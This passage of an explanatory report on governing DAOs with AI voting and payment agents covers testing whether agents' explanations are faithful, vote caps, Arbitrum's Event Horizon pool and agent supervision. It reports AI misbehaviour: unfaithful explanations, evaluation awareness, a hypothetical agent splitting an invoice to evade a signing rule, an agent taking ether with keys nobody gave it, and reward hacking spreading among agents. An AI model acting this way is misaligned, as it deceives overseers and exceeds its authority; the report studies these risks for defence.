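Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. If *a* is the share of correct predictions without explanations and *b* the share with them, the score is

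(*b* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 30 per cent, because accuracy has risen by 6 of a possible 20 points. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained information about how they decide.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 per cent, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8 per cent. Deciding which grants deserve money involves value judgements, so a DAO should perhaps expect scores nearer the bottom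 of that range.

A model's own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer. The DAO would therefore lose little if a reviewer's model explained the delegate agent's votes.

### How 2026 models compare with earlier ones

The best newer models acknowledge hints far more often than the two that Anthropic tested in 2025, but the worst are no better than DeepSeek-R1 was. The comparison is rough because the rate depends on how the cases are judged. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Hints are also becoming less useful as a test, since they change stronger models' answers less often.

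Larger models explain themselves better up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten fairly small models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But explanations did not clearly improve with size among the large commercial models that Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested.

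Those models included Claude 4.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so a DAO should test the explanations of the agent it uses instead of relying on older results.

### Asking the agent what would change its vote

A counterfactual is easy to test, but models are bad at producing useful ones. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by having them make predictions and then name a change that would reverse each one. When the size of the change wasn't specified, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was often very large. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, 46 per cent of its answers gave the largest house the data allowed. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often named changes too small to work. On predictions of people's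 income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

The delegate agent might likewise tell the developers that it would support the app for 1 dollar, which is true but too low to be useful. It might also give a more useful figure, such as 115,000 dollars, that is false. A reviewer can find the amount at which the agent's vote changes by testing different amounts. If the agent votes yes at 60,000 dollars and no at 120,000, the reviewer tries 90,000, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Four trials narrow it to a range of 3,750 dollars.

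Explanations can look better without being more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify their main reasons before editing the text, the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' verdicts less often.

### Looking inside the model

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of another model's behaviour and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the link appeared in one tool's output only 0.6 per cent of the time.

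The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find habits that others had deliberately trained into a model, so they may be useful for investigating a suspected backdoor. But they need access to the model's internals, which a DAO doesn't have if its agent uses a closed model. Requiring them for ordinary votes would be premature.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success editing the prompt and running the model again. Google's Gemma 3 model misread a short program in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because of two variables named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. In another case, they traced a model's willingness to help an employee dodge a safety review to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A reviewer should therefore sometimes edit the agent's standing instructions as well as the proposal.

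### An explanation for the rejected grant

The example DAO could adopt this rule:

With every vote on a grant, the delegate agent publishes the part of its mandate it applied, each fact that decided the vote, and a change that would reverse the vote. Reviewers check the facts, make the change and run the decision again. They publish the results before voting closes.

For the mobile app, the agent might publish this:

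> The delegate agent votes no. Its mandate is to choose the option that best serves users for the money, and the DAO paid $60,000 for a similar app in 2025. It would vote yes at $60,000 or less. The team's lack of a record in the DAO did not affect its vote.

The reviewer first looks up the 2025 payment. If the DAO really paid 110,000 dollars, the explanation fails at once. If the figure is right, the reviewer makes two copies of the application. One lowers the price to 60,000 dollars. The other keeps the original price but gives the team three successful projects for the DAO. The agent then votes 30 times on each copy and on the original. The results might look like this:

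| Version of the application | "No" votes if the explanation passes | "No" votes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Price lowered to 60,000 dollars | 2 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Team has a record in the DAO | 28 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

In their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved the rate by at most 15. By that standard, the explanation in the middle column passes, because lowering the price moved the rate by 90 points and changing the team's record moved it by about 3. In the last column, the price moved the rate by only 10 points and the team's record moved it by 87, so the agent was rejecting newcomers while giving the price as its reason.

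The "no" vote might still be right in the second case, because the app may well cost too much. But members would be arguing about the wrong fact, and the developers could halve their price, reapply and still be rejected.

### Making the test fair

As in the admission test, one run is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can also vary between runs. Even 30 runs can mislead if the agent is undecided. If it votes no half the time, the share of no votes in two sets of 30 runs on the same application will differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time. Under its mandate, an agent that undecided should have abstained. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same text, the reviewer can use 30 rewordings of the application instead.

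An honest explanation can also fail the test. Suppose the app is too expensive and also duplicates one the DAO already has. Lowering the price would not change the no vote, even though the price was a real reason for it. The rule therefore requires every fact that decided the vote, and the reviewer should change these facts one at a time and then all together.

The edited application has to be internally consistent. If the reviewer lowers the headline price but not the budget table, the agent may vote no because the figures conflict. Each run should also start in a fresh session, since an agent that can see its earlier vote may repeat it.

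The runs should also look like live votes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. If the agent can search the forum, it will find the original application and notice the changes, so the reviewer should supply the search results from the log, edited to match the changed application.

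Karvonen and colleagues paid 1 to 2 dollars for a full investigation with 5 to 15 edits. At that price, testing 100 votes a year would cost 100 to 200 dollars, though long proposals and forum threads would raise the cost.

Explanations that sound testable can mislead, though operators may be tempted to train agents to write them. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims about what the model would have done in other circumstances, and these claims were often wrong.

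### Whether people should meet the same standard

Human delegates' published reasons may be no more reliable than an agent's. In an experiment reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A delegate who says a grant costs too much may similarly be objecting out of dislike for the applicant without realising it.

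A stricter standard for agents could also make their decisions worse. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can reduce its accuracy. An agent that must name a fact that would reverse each vote may give more weight to facts that are easy to state, such as price, than to ones that matter more, such as whether anyone needs the app. Nobody knows how often human delegates would fail the same test, so an agent that fails one time in ten might still explain its votes more honestly than they do.

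On the other side, Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. A hidden bias in the delegate agent would affect every proposal it votes on. A human delegate's bias would too, but a reviewer can have the agent judge the same proposal 30 times with no memory of its earlier answers, which isn't possible with a person.

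The practical argument for a higher standard is better because it doesn't depend on people being more honest than agents. The DAO can check whether the facts any delegate cites are true and whether they are good reasons, and run the third check only on agents. It should treat one failure as a reason to look more closely, and a pattern of failures as a fault that the operator must fix.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

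The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, other than one for critical infrastructure;
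- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already gives them the right.

The last condition matters because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people rights over some fully automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that the AI Act's right applies only where the GDPR's does not.

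The developers probably could not use the AI Act's right to an explanation, because a private organisation's grants for apps are not on the Act's list. They would have a stronger case if an agent decided whether to end their contracts, because managing workers is on the list. The GDPR might help an individual applicant if AI agents alone made the final decision, as in the last stage of *QOC DAO*. In the example DAO, people cast most of the votes, so the decision is hard to call fully automated.

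*Article 86*, on a separate website about the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before then.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not require the deployer to test whether the stated reasons affected the decision. A DAO might therefore comply by passing on a clear rationale that would fail the example DAO's test.

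### Rules that explain themselves

For routine decisions, a DAO can avoid most of this work by using a simple rule instead of a language model. The delegate agent could vote to renew a contract whenever the supplier delivered last year's work, the price has risen by at most 3 per cent and the treasury can still cover three years of contracts. If it votes no and gives a 5 per cent price rise as the reason, that is the real reason, and members can confirm it in a minute.

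But suppliers can exploit a rule they can read. A supplier that raised its price by 3 per cent every year would charge 34 per cent more after ten years without losing a vote. Members can at least foresee this and limit the total increase. A language model's preferences are harder for suppliers to exploit, but harder for members to find and correct.

A model and a rule can work together. Young describes an earlier method in which a model translates a question into a short program, which then computes the answer. The program is a faithful explanation of how it computed the answer, although the model may have translated the question wrongly. For a renewal, the delegate agent's model could read the proposal and fill in the price, and the rule would decide the vote. Reviewers would then only have to check that the model had copied the price correctly.

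This doesn't work for open-ended decisions. Balietti and colleagues warn that systems built on code are not designed for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as creativity. The DAO could have a model score the mobile app's usefulness from 1 to 10 and approve anything above 6, but reviewers would then have to test the score as they tested the vote.

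## Setting the terms on which agents vote

An agent that explains every vote honestly can still have too much power. The example DAO's delegate agent usually casts 37.5 per cent of the votes. Before limiting that share, members should decide whose votes an agent may cast. A personal agent votes for one member, while a shared agent, such as the delegate agent, votes for many. An agent could also have votes of its own.

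### A personal agent for every member

Buterin favours personal agents. In January 2026 he named privacy and decision fatigue as the two main barriers to better DAOs, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). He wrote that people join in eagerly for the first month but lose interest if they have to make decisions every week.

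On 21 February Vitalik Buterin posted a proposal on X to give each member a language model that learns from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, and votes as they would. If the model was uncertain, it would prompt its owner for a decision and supply the relevant context. Members who delegate their votes to another person often lose their influence afterwards, whereas the owner of a personal agent could keep correcting it. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him calling the alternative, "AI becomes the government", dystopian and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong".

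Under the proposal, software would also gather many participants' views and show them where they agree before anyone decides. Cryptography would hide who voted and what they chose. For confidential matters such as a pay dispute, a member's model could read the private data in a secure environment and send out only its judgement.

MEXC, a crypto exchange that carried a news report on the proposal, describes agents that flag only critical issues to their owners. A DAO could require an agent to consult its owner whenever it is unsure and also whenever a proposal would spend more than 1 million dollars. The spending threshold would help because a model can be confident and wrong about a large payment.

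The token buyback would have passed if accurate personal agents had cast the votes, because each would have followed its owner's wishes instead of the shared agent's mandate.

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's diagnosis but argues that people should cast their own votes, in secret, with AI limited to reading, because voting expresses a person's values directly and an agent has to interpret them. The argument has some merit, since a person may change their mind on reading a proposal, and a model that predicts from past opinions could miss the change. But BeTrueCore's design, which nobody has built yet, requires each participant to make seven decisions a day, taking one to two hours in all, which is a lot to ask of people who tire of one vote a week.

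### What happened at Arbitrum

The fullest public record of personal agents comes from Event Horizon, a voting pool for small holders on Arbitrum. In September 2024, Arbitrum's DAO lent the pool 7 million ARB governance tokens for a year to bring in more voters. Before the loan, about seven people voted through the pool on a typical proposal. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of 15.2 voters over five proposals in October and about 18 in December. A delegate complaining in *Event Horizon Updates* recalled a forecast of more than 2,600 voters.

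In spring 2025 Event Horizon switched to AI agents. A member answered a few questions in under two minutes, and an agent then voted on every proposal according to the answers. Event Horizon reported that the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. This is good evidence that effort was keeping people away, but it doesn't show that the agents voted as their owners wished. Event Horizon suggested treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but that would also count members who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied.

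Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents that match their owners 90 per cent of the time are better than 10 people voting by hand. Whether this is true depends on which way the agents err. Suppose 45 per cent of owners support a proposal, 55 per cent oppose it, and 90 per cent of agents vote as their owners would. If the errors are random, one in ten agents on each side votes the wrong way, and the proposal fails with 46 per cent in favour. If every error favours the proposal, it passes with 55 per cent.

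One person can also control several agents by opening several accounts. Shortly before the switch, somebody used fake accounts to sway the pool. Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses, blocking services that disguise them, and reading members' conversations with their agents to look for suspicious similarities. It also let the group of signers who held the tokens veto the result of each pool vote within 22 hours.

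To reassure other delegates, Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and its voting pool was likely to decide it. The pool could then have done little harm, but it would have had little purpose, because its members would have voted only when their votes made no difference. An opponent could also have forced the pool to abstain by making a vote look close.

L2BEAT, a research group that is also an Arbitrum delegate, proposed cutting the loan to 100,000 ARB. It argued that the DAO had approved a pool for human voters and had never voted on the move to AI agents. The cut won, and the signers began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The pool's own voters had backed the cut by 189 votes to 25, with three for ending the loan. Divided among 150 voters, the remaining tokens came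 to about 667 each, below the 1,000 that Event Horizon had used as the threshold for a meaningful vote.

The pool continued operating, and Goverland shows 385 votes in it on a council election in December 2025. But Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio* shows only two on a proposal the following March, so a large number of agents at one vote doesn't guarantee steady participation.

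### A shared agent, and NEAR's plan for one

Shared agents are easier to audit because there is only one mandate and one log to check. Cybergov, the three-model delegate on Polkadot, publishes a reason for each vote. It sometimes abstains, as all three models did on *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*, Internoun sought voting power from the same Polkadot programme for GoverNoun, an agent its makers describe as already live on Ethereum.

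NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three phases. In the first, planned for the end of 2025, agents would support human decisions through a dashboard that evaluates proposals. A delegate agent would vote on people's behalf from the first quarter of 2026, and a manager agent would organise groups of decision-makers from the second quarter.

The delegate agent would vote based on the dashboard's evaluations, which at first would cover clarity, completeness, use of the right template and fit with NEAR's mission and priorities. Proposal authors could run their drafts through the same evaluation before publishing. This would improve careless proposals, but it would also let an author keep rewriting a bad one until the agent would approve it. Users could copy the agent and adjust its criteria, though copies built on the same evaluations would share their faults. One forum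 reply said it was too early to rely on an agent with much voting power and recommended a limit.

The dashboard reached an early test version in late 2025. The delegate agent seems to have been delayed or dropped, since it appears in neither NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap*, which lists priorities for each quarter of 2026, nor House of Stake's mandate for April to December. Token holders were still deciding by ordinary vote in November, when they backed a lower cap on new tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026).

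### An agent with votes of its own

The third design, in which an agent holds tokens for itself, is the hardest to justify because there are no delegators who can take the tokens back. An AI agent cannot legally own anything, so its tokens belong to a person or company, and the DAO should treat the votes as theirs. A design such as the final stage of *QOC DAO*, in which agents score proposals with no human review, gives agents votes without any tokens. Even Event Horizon, which sees AI voting as inevitable, said it did not want thousands of independent agents deciding the fate of DAOs.

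NEAR's planned manager agent would add and remove members of groups such as committees, but would not vote. The roadmap stresses that the agent would decide only who makes decisions. That can be a greater power than voting, because an agent that chose three members of a five-person committee could shape every decision the committee made.

### Capping votes when turnout is low

Because so few people vote, a cap set as a percentage of all tokens would barely restrain the delegate agent. It has 3 per cent of the supply, so a 5 per cent cap would let it cast all 3 million of its votes. In a week when the other voters cast only 2 million, the agent would have 60 per cent of the vote and decide every proposal alone.

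A cap on the agent's share of the votes counted adjusts to turnout. If *H* is the number of other votes and *c* is the cap, the agent's counted votes can be at most

*H* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*).

With 5 million other votes and a cap of 10 per cent, that is 5 million × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56 million. (Ten per cent of the original 8 million would be 0.8 million, but once the excess votes are gone, 0.8 million is almost 14 per cent of the remaining total.)

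| | No cap | 10 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's votes counted | 3 million | 0.56 million |
| Agent's share of the count | 37.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Share of the other 5 million votes the agent's side needs | Over 20 per cent | Over 44.4 per cent |
| Result of the buyback vote | Fails | Passes |

With the cap, the agent can change the result only when the other voters are fairly evenly divided. But the cap limits good votes as well as bad ones, and would have let the buyback pass even though it breaks the three-year spending limit in the agent's mandate. It also reduces each delegated token to less than a fifth of a vote. This disadvantages the agent's 60 delegators, though they could get their full votes back by voting themselves. If the DAO has a quorum, it should count all 3 million tokens towards it, or the cap could cause proposals to fail for lack of turnout.

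An operator can defeat a cap on each account by splitting its tokens among several accounts. If the 3 million tokens were spread evenly over four addresses, each would have 0.75 million of the 8 million votes, or 9.4 per cent, and every vote would count. A cap on each operator prevents this for declared agents, but undeclared agents could still get round it.

A cap that applied only to agents could also leave in place a worse concentration of voting power among other delegates. In January 2026, five of House of Stake's 355 registered delegates together had enough voting power for a majority, according to its *Key Principles for HoS Constitutional Documents and our Roadmap in 2026*. If the ordinary rules already limit every delegate, the agent rules need only require that the limit apply to the combined votes of agents that share an operator or a model.

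### When agents make the same mistakes

As with Cybergov's three models, having several delegates helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five delegates each vote correctly 70 per cent of the time and err independently. The chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.837,

so the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Five copies of one agent that always err together are right only 70 per cent of the time, however many more copies join them. If the five vote as one on half the proposals and independently on the rest, the figure is 76.8 per cent.

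Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would coincide a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Newer models may behave differently.

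The 60 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no vote, where two wrong voters always agree. A DAO should look instead at how often both agents are wrong about the same proposal, which it can measure with its own admission test. If two agents each fail 30 of 100 cases independently, they should share about nine failures. If they share 25, the second agent is right in only five of the cases the first gets wrong, and members should treat the two almost as one voter.

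Personal agents have the same weakness. Their owners may want different things, but if most of the agents run on one model, they could all misread the same budget, or one planted sentence could sway them all. In September 2025, Buterin warned that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant instructions "in as many places as they can", ForkLog reported.

Paying delegates for good votes could make shared errors profitable. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about their pay and the effort of studying a proposal, which fairly describes a company that runs agents. When one answer looks more likely from the start, no payment rule gives these delegates a strict incentive to vote honestly at every level of effort. If all delegates put in the same effort, a rule that pays only members of a large enough winning majority does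 better than dividing the money in proportion, but dishonest voting can also be stable under that rule. If many delegates run the same model, they can form a large majority by making the same mistake, and the rule would pay them for it.

### Disclosure and caps by model

Members can count shared errors only if they know which agents share a model. The DAO already records the operator and model of each agent it admits, so publishing these details takes little extra work. But publishing them also helps anyone who wants to tailor a misleading proposal to a particular model.

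A cap on each model is less attractive than a cap on each operator. Two companies that used the same model would have to share one allowance, and a company could avoid the cap by switching to a slightly different or worse model. The cap would also miss different models that make similar mistakes. Reviewers could instead combine the allowances of any agents that share most of their failures in the admission test, although operators would probably dispute how much overlap should count.

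### Votes reserved for people

Some votes are too closely tied to the agents' own powers for agents to take part. The clearest cases are changes to the agent rules and the admission of new agents. A DAO might also reserve the choice of auditor and any upgrade of its voting contract for human members.

The contract can exclude only declared agents. Excluding the delegate agent also shifts power to other large voters. If everyone else voted in the same numbers as on the buyback, the ten largest holders would cast 68 per cent of the votes on any reserved matter. A DAO with holdings this concentrated should keep the reserved list short or require a larger majority for the matters on it.

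### Time to override an agent

If the agent announces its vote a few days before the deadline, holders who disagree can cast their own votes instead. Event Horizon let members preview their agent's vote and tell the agent to vote differently. The chance to override protects the minority among a shared agent's delegators, and it can change results even if few people use it. With no cap, the buyback would have passed if holders with just over 0.6 million of the agent's 3 million tokens had overridden it, because each token that switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

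Delegators can override the agent's vote only if the voting contract allows it. Many contracts fix who controls each vote at the moment a proposal opens. Event Horizon had a similar problem in 2024, when new members found they couldn't vote on proposals that were already open. Announcing the agent's vote early also gives other voters time to react. A large holder who sees that the agent will vote no knows how many extra votes to find. Most delegators won't be watching, so the agent should contact them directly about any proposal that its vote could decide.

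### Delegations that expire

Holders often leave their votes with a delegate no matter what the delegate does. House of Stake found that some delegates had gained substantial voting power while rarely voting. An expiry date on a delegation makes holders choose again, which is especially useful if the agent's model has changed since they delegated.

HackQuest's *Regent*, a prototype from a programming contest, builds the limits into the agent's permission. The holder lets an agent cast up to a set number of votes in one DAO until a set date, and do nothing else. The holder can withdraw the permission at any time with a single transaction.

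Expiry lowers turnout because some holders will forget to renew. If holders of half the delegate agent's tokens let their delegations lapse and don't vote themselves, turnout falls from 8 million to 6.5 million tokens, and the agent's share falls from 37.5 to 23 per cent. Winning back lapsed holders can be expensive. For ENS DAO's 90,000-token delegation scheme, avsa.eth planned a publicity campaign and free transactions on top of the monthly rewards. A DAO can limit the drop in turnout by sending reminders and making renewal free.

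### Secret ballots and audits

Buterin wants votes to be private partly because public votes are easy to buy. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in spring 2025 a user paid about 10,000 dollars to vote with 19.3 million ARB in an Arbitrum committee election. The tokens were worth more than 6.5 million dollars. If ballots are secret, a buyer can't check that the seller voted as agreed, so the vote is worth less to the buyer.

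But the owner of a personal agent also needs to check how it voted, and the owner can show any proof of that vote to a vote buyer. MACI, a voting system that BeTrueCore's design uses, partly solves this problem by letting a voter secretly replace an earlier vote. The owner can see and correct the vote the agent prepared, while a buyer who sees the same vote can't tell whether it is final. However, MACI in its usual form relies on a coordinator who can read every vote.

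Secrecy protects members less if a company runs their agents. The company could sell thousands of votes at once, and the members might never find out. It could also read what members had told their agents, as Event Horizon did to catch fake accounts. Members would have better privacy if they ran their agents on their own devices, but the DAO would then find it harder to detect one person running 50 agents.

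Secret ballots can also hide the misconduct that a DAO wants to punish. Arbitrum's rules for the December 2025 council election required a second vote to confirm any candidate who won a seat because of purchased votes. Nobody could apply such a rule without knowing which votes were for sale and which candidates received them.

A DAO can reasonably treat the two kinds of agent differently. A shared agent should vote in public, because its delegators have to judge its record and an auditor has to match each vote to the log. A personal agent, which votes for one person, can keep that person's vote as private as one cast by hand.

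### Terms for the delegate agent

The example DAO might adopt these terms:

> The operator publishes the delegate agent's vote and reasons at least three days before voting closes, and any delegator may then vote with their own tokens instead. Agents run by one operator may together have at most 10 per cent of the votes counted. Agents may not vote on the agent rules or on admitting agents. A delegation to an agent lapses after a year unless the delegator renews it.

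The buyback would pass under these terms unless more of the other voters opposed it, so the DAO would have to rely on the treasury contract to enforce the three-year spending limit. Members who come to trust the agent can raise its cap later. With a 20 per cent cap, 1.25 million of its 3 million votes would count if the other voters again cast 5 million.

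## Supervising and suspending agents and changing their rules

Some breaches of an agent's rules pass every automatic check, so someone has to watch the agent and be able to stop it. In the example DAO, the operator agent may pay up to 50,000 dollars a day, and two members must sign any larger payment. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 80,000 dollars and the agent pays half on Monday and half on Tuesday. The treasury contract accepts both payments because each is under the cap and goes to an approved supplier. The supplier was owed the money, so it won't complain. But the agent has avoided the two-signature rule, and it could pay a false invoice the same way.

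### Who watches the agent

The operating company is best placed to notice wrong payments, since it runs the software, but it has to repay them and so has a reason to keep quiet. The auditor is independent but comes only once a month. The DAO therefore needs its own reviewers. Members could elect five, and every three days the next in turn would make the check that renews the agent's permission to spend.

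Outsiders can also help spot harmful proposals. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that the crypto exchange's monitoring picked up a proposal apparently designed to gain access to a DAO's treasury of about 1.2 million dollars, with fewer than 48 hours left before it could take effect. The example DAO should let anyone send the reviewers a warning, whether or not they hold tokens.

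Reviewers should judge a breach by what the agent did, not by how much money was lost. *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* (Lyon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI research agent took ether from a wallet using recovery phrases that anyone could find. It was testnet ether, which developers use to test software and which has no real value. But an agent that uses a key nobody gave it has exceeded its authority, and reviewers should stop the operator agent at once if it does the same.

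### Whether supervising agents saves work

Metagov is a non-profit research collective that studies how online communities govern themselves. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider cites its recent research for the argument that AI in governance probably just replaces the work people do now with managing bots.

*Online Governance Surfaces and Attention Economies* (Schneider, Nabben and colleagues, 2025), a related Metagov paper, treats people's attention as a scarce resource that a governance system can waste. It draws on three case studies of blockchain projects and proposes questions for designers, such as which tasks need attention and what people get in return for it. An extract in P2P Foundation's *Criteria for Analyzing the Governance of Attention in Online Communities* warns that AI may make information easier to reach while hiding the assumptions behind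 it. The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how many hours AI saves or wastes.

A rough estimate for the example DAO suggests that the time an agent saves depends on the task. If a person needs ten minutes to pay an invoice, 300 invoices a month take 50 hours. With the operator agent, people might spend ten hours a month on the three-day checks and seven and a half hours confirming 30 invoices with suppliers, so the agent would save more than 30 hours.

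The delegate agent does much worse. A human delegate who spends two hours on each of five proposals a month works 120 hours a year. Writing 100 pairs of test cases for the agent, at half an hour a pair, takes 50 hours. If its model changes twice a year and this work is repeated each time, the total is 100 hours a year, not counting time spent checking explanations. Agents save work when they repeat a task many times, and voting on five proposals a month isn't enough repetition.

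Supervision also moves work from many people to a few. Maintainers of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, banned AI contributions after agents made it easy to submit code. One maintainer, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, said that review is still manual work for a few core developers. For *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 20 people who run community-governed social networks, where volunteers already have heavy workloads. The operators insisted that people stay accountable for what AI does and that its actions be reversible. Meeting either demand takes work, so the example DAO should pay its reviewers.

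### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why having one agent check another may not be enough, though it would reduce the reviewers' work. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly, much as the operator agent did when it split the invoice.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

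In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so cheats were accepted and honest solutions rejected. The rates for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments and are only roughly comparable:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7 per cent |
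| A record containing only honest work | 4 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94 per cent |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 per cent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 per cent |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20 per cent |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82 per cent |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the agents it checked. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

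Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This doesn't show that every Claude model is safe, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

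All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest work could not pass, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most invoices don't give an agent a task it can't complete honestly, but the 80,000-dollar one comes close if the agent has been told to pay on time and both human signers are on holiday.

### What the study means for supervising agents

A supervising agent could compare every payment with its invoice, and Vaid's reviewer suggests it might catch nearly all split payments. The agent should warn a person before the treasury contract releases the money. In the study, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

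The operator agent should not be able to read about payments that reviewers have rejected. It needs only the invoice, the contract and a list of what it has already paid, although the auditor needs a complete log. This precaution is sensible but unproven. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading.

The wording of instructions also affects whether agents cheat. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and they were not told this. An instruction such as "the contract accepts payments under 50,000 dollars" could have a similar effect on the operator agent. Telling the agent which invoices need signatures would be safer.

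A supervising agent might become more lenient after seeing bad work approved, though Vaid did not test this. The supervisor should therefore judge each payment without seeing its own earlier decisions, and people should check a sample of what it approves.

### A fast stop and a slow one

One person with the power to stop an agent can act quickly, but may make a mistake or abuse that power. Requiring a vote of all the members makes a wrongful stop unlikely, but the agent may go on doing damage for a week while they vote.

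Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of seeing an urgent message within an hour, and a 2 per cent chance in any month of wanting to stop the agent for a bad reason. If they act independently, the chance that at least one sees the message within the hour is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent.

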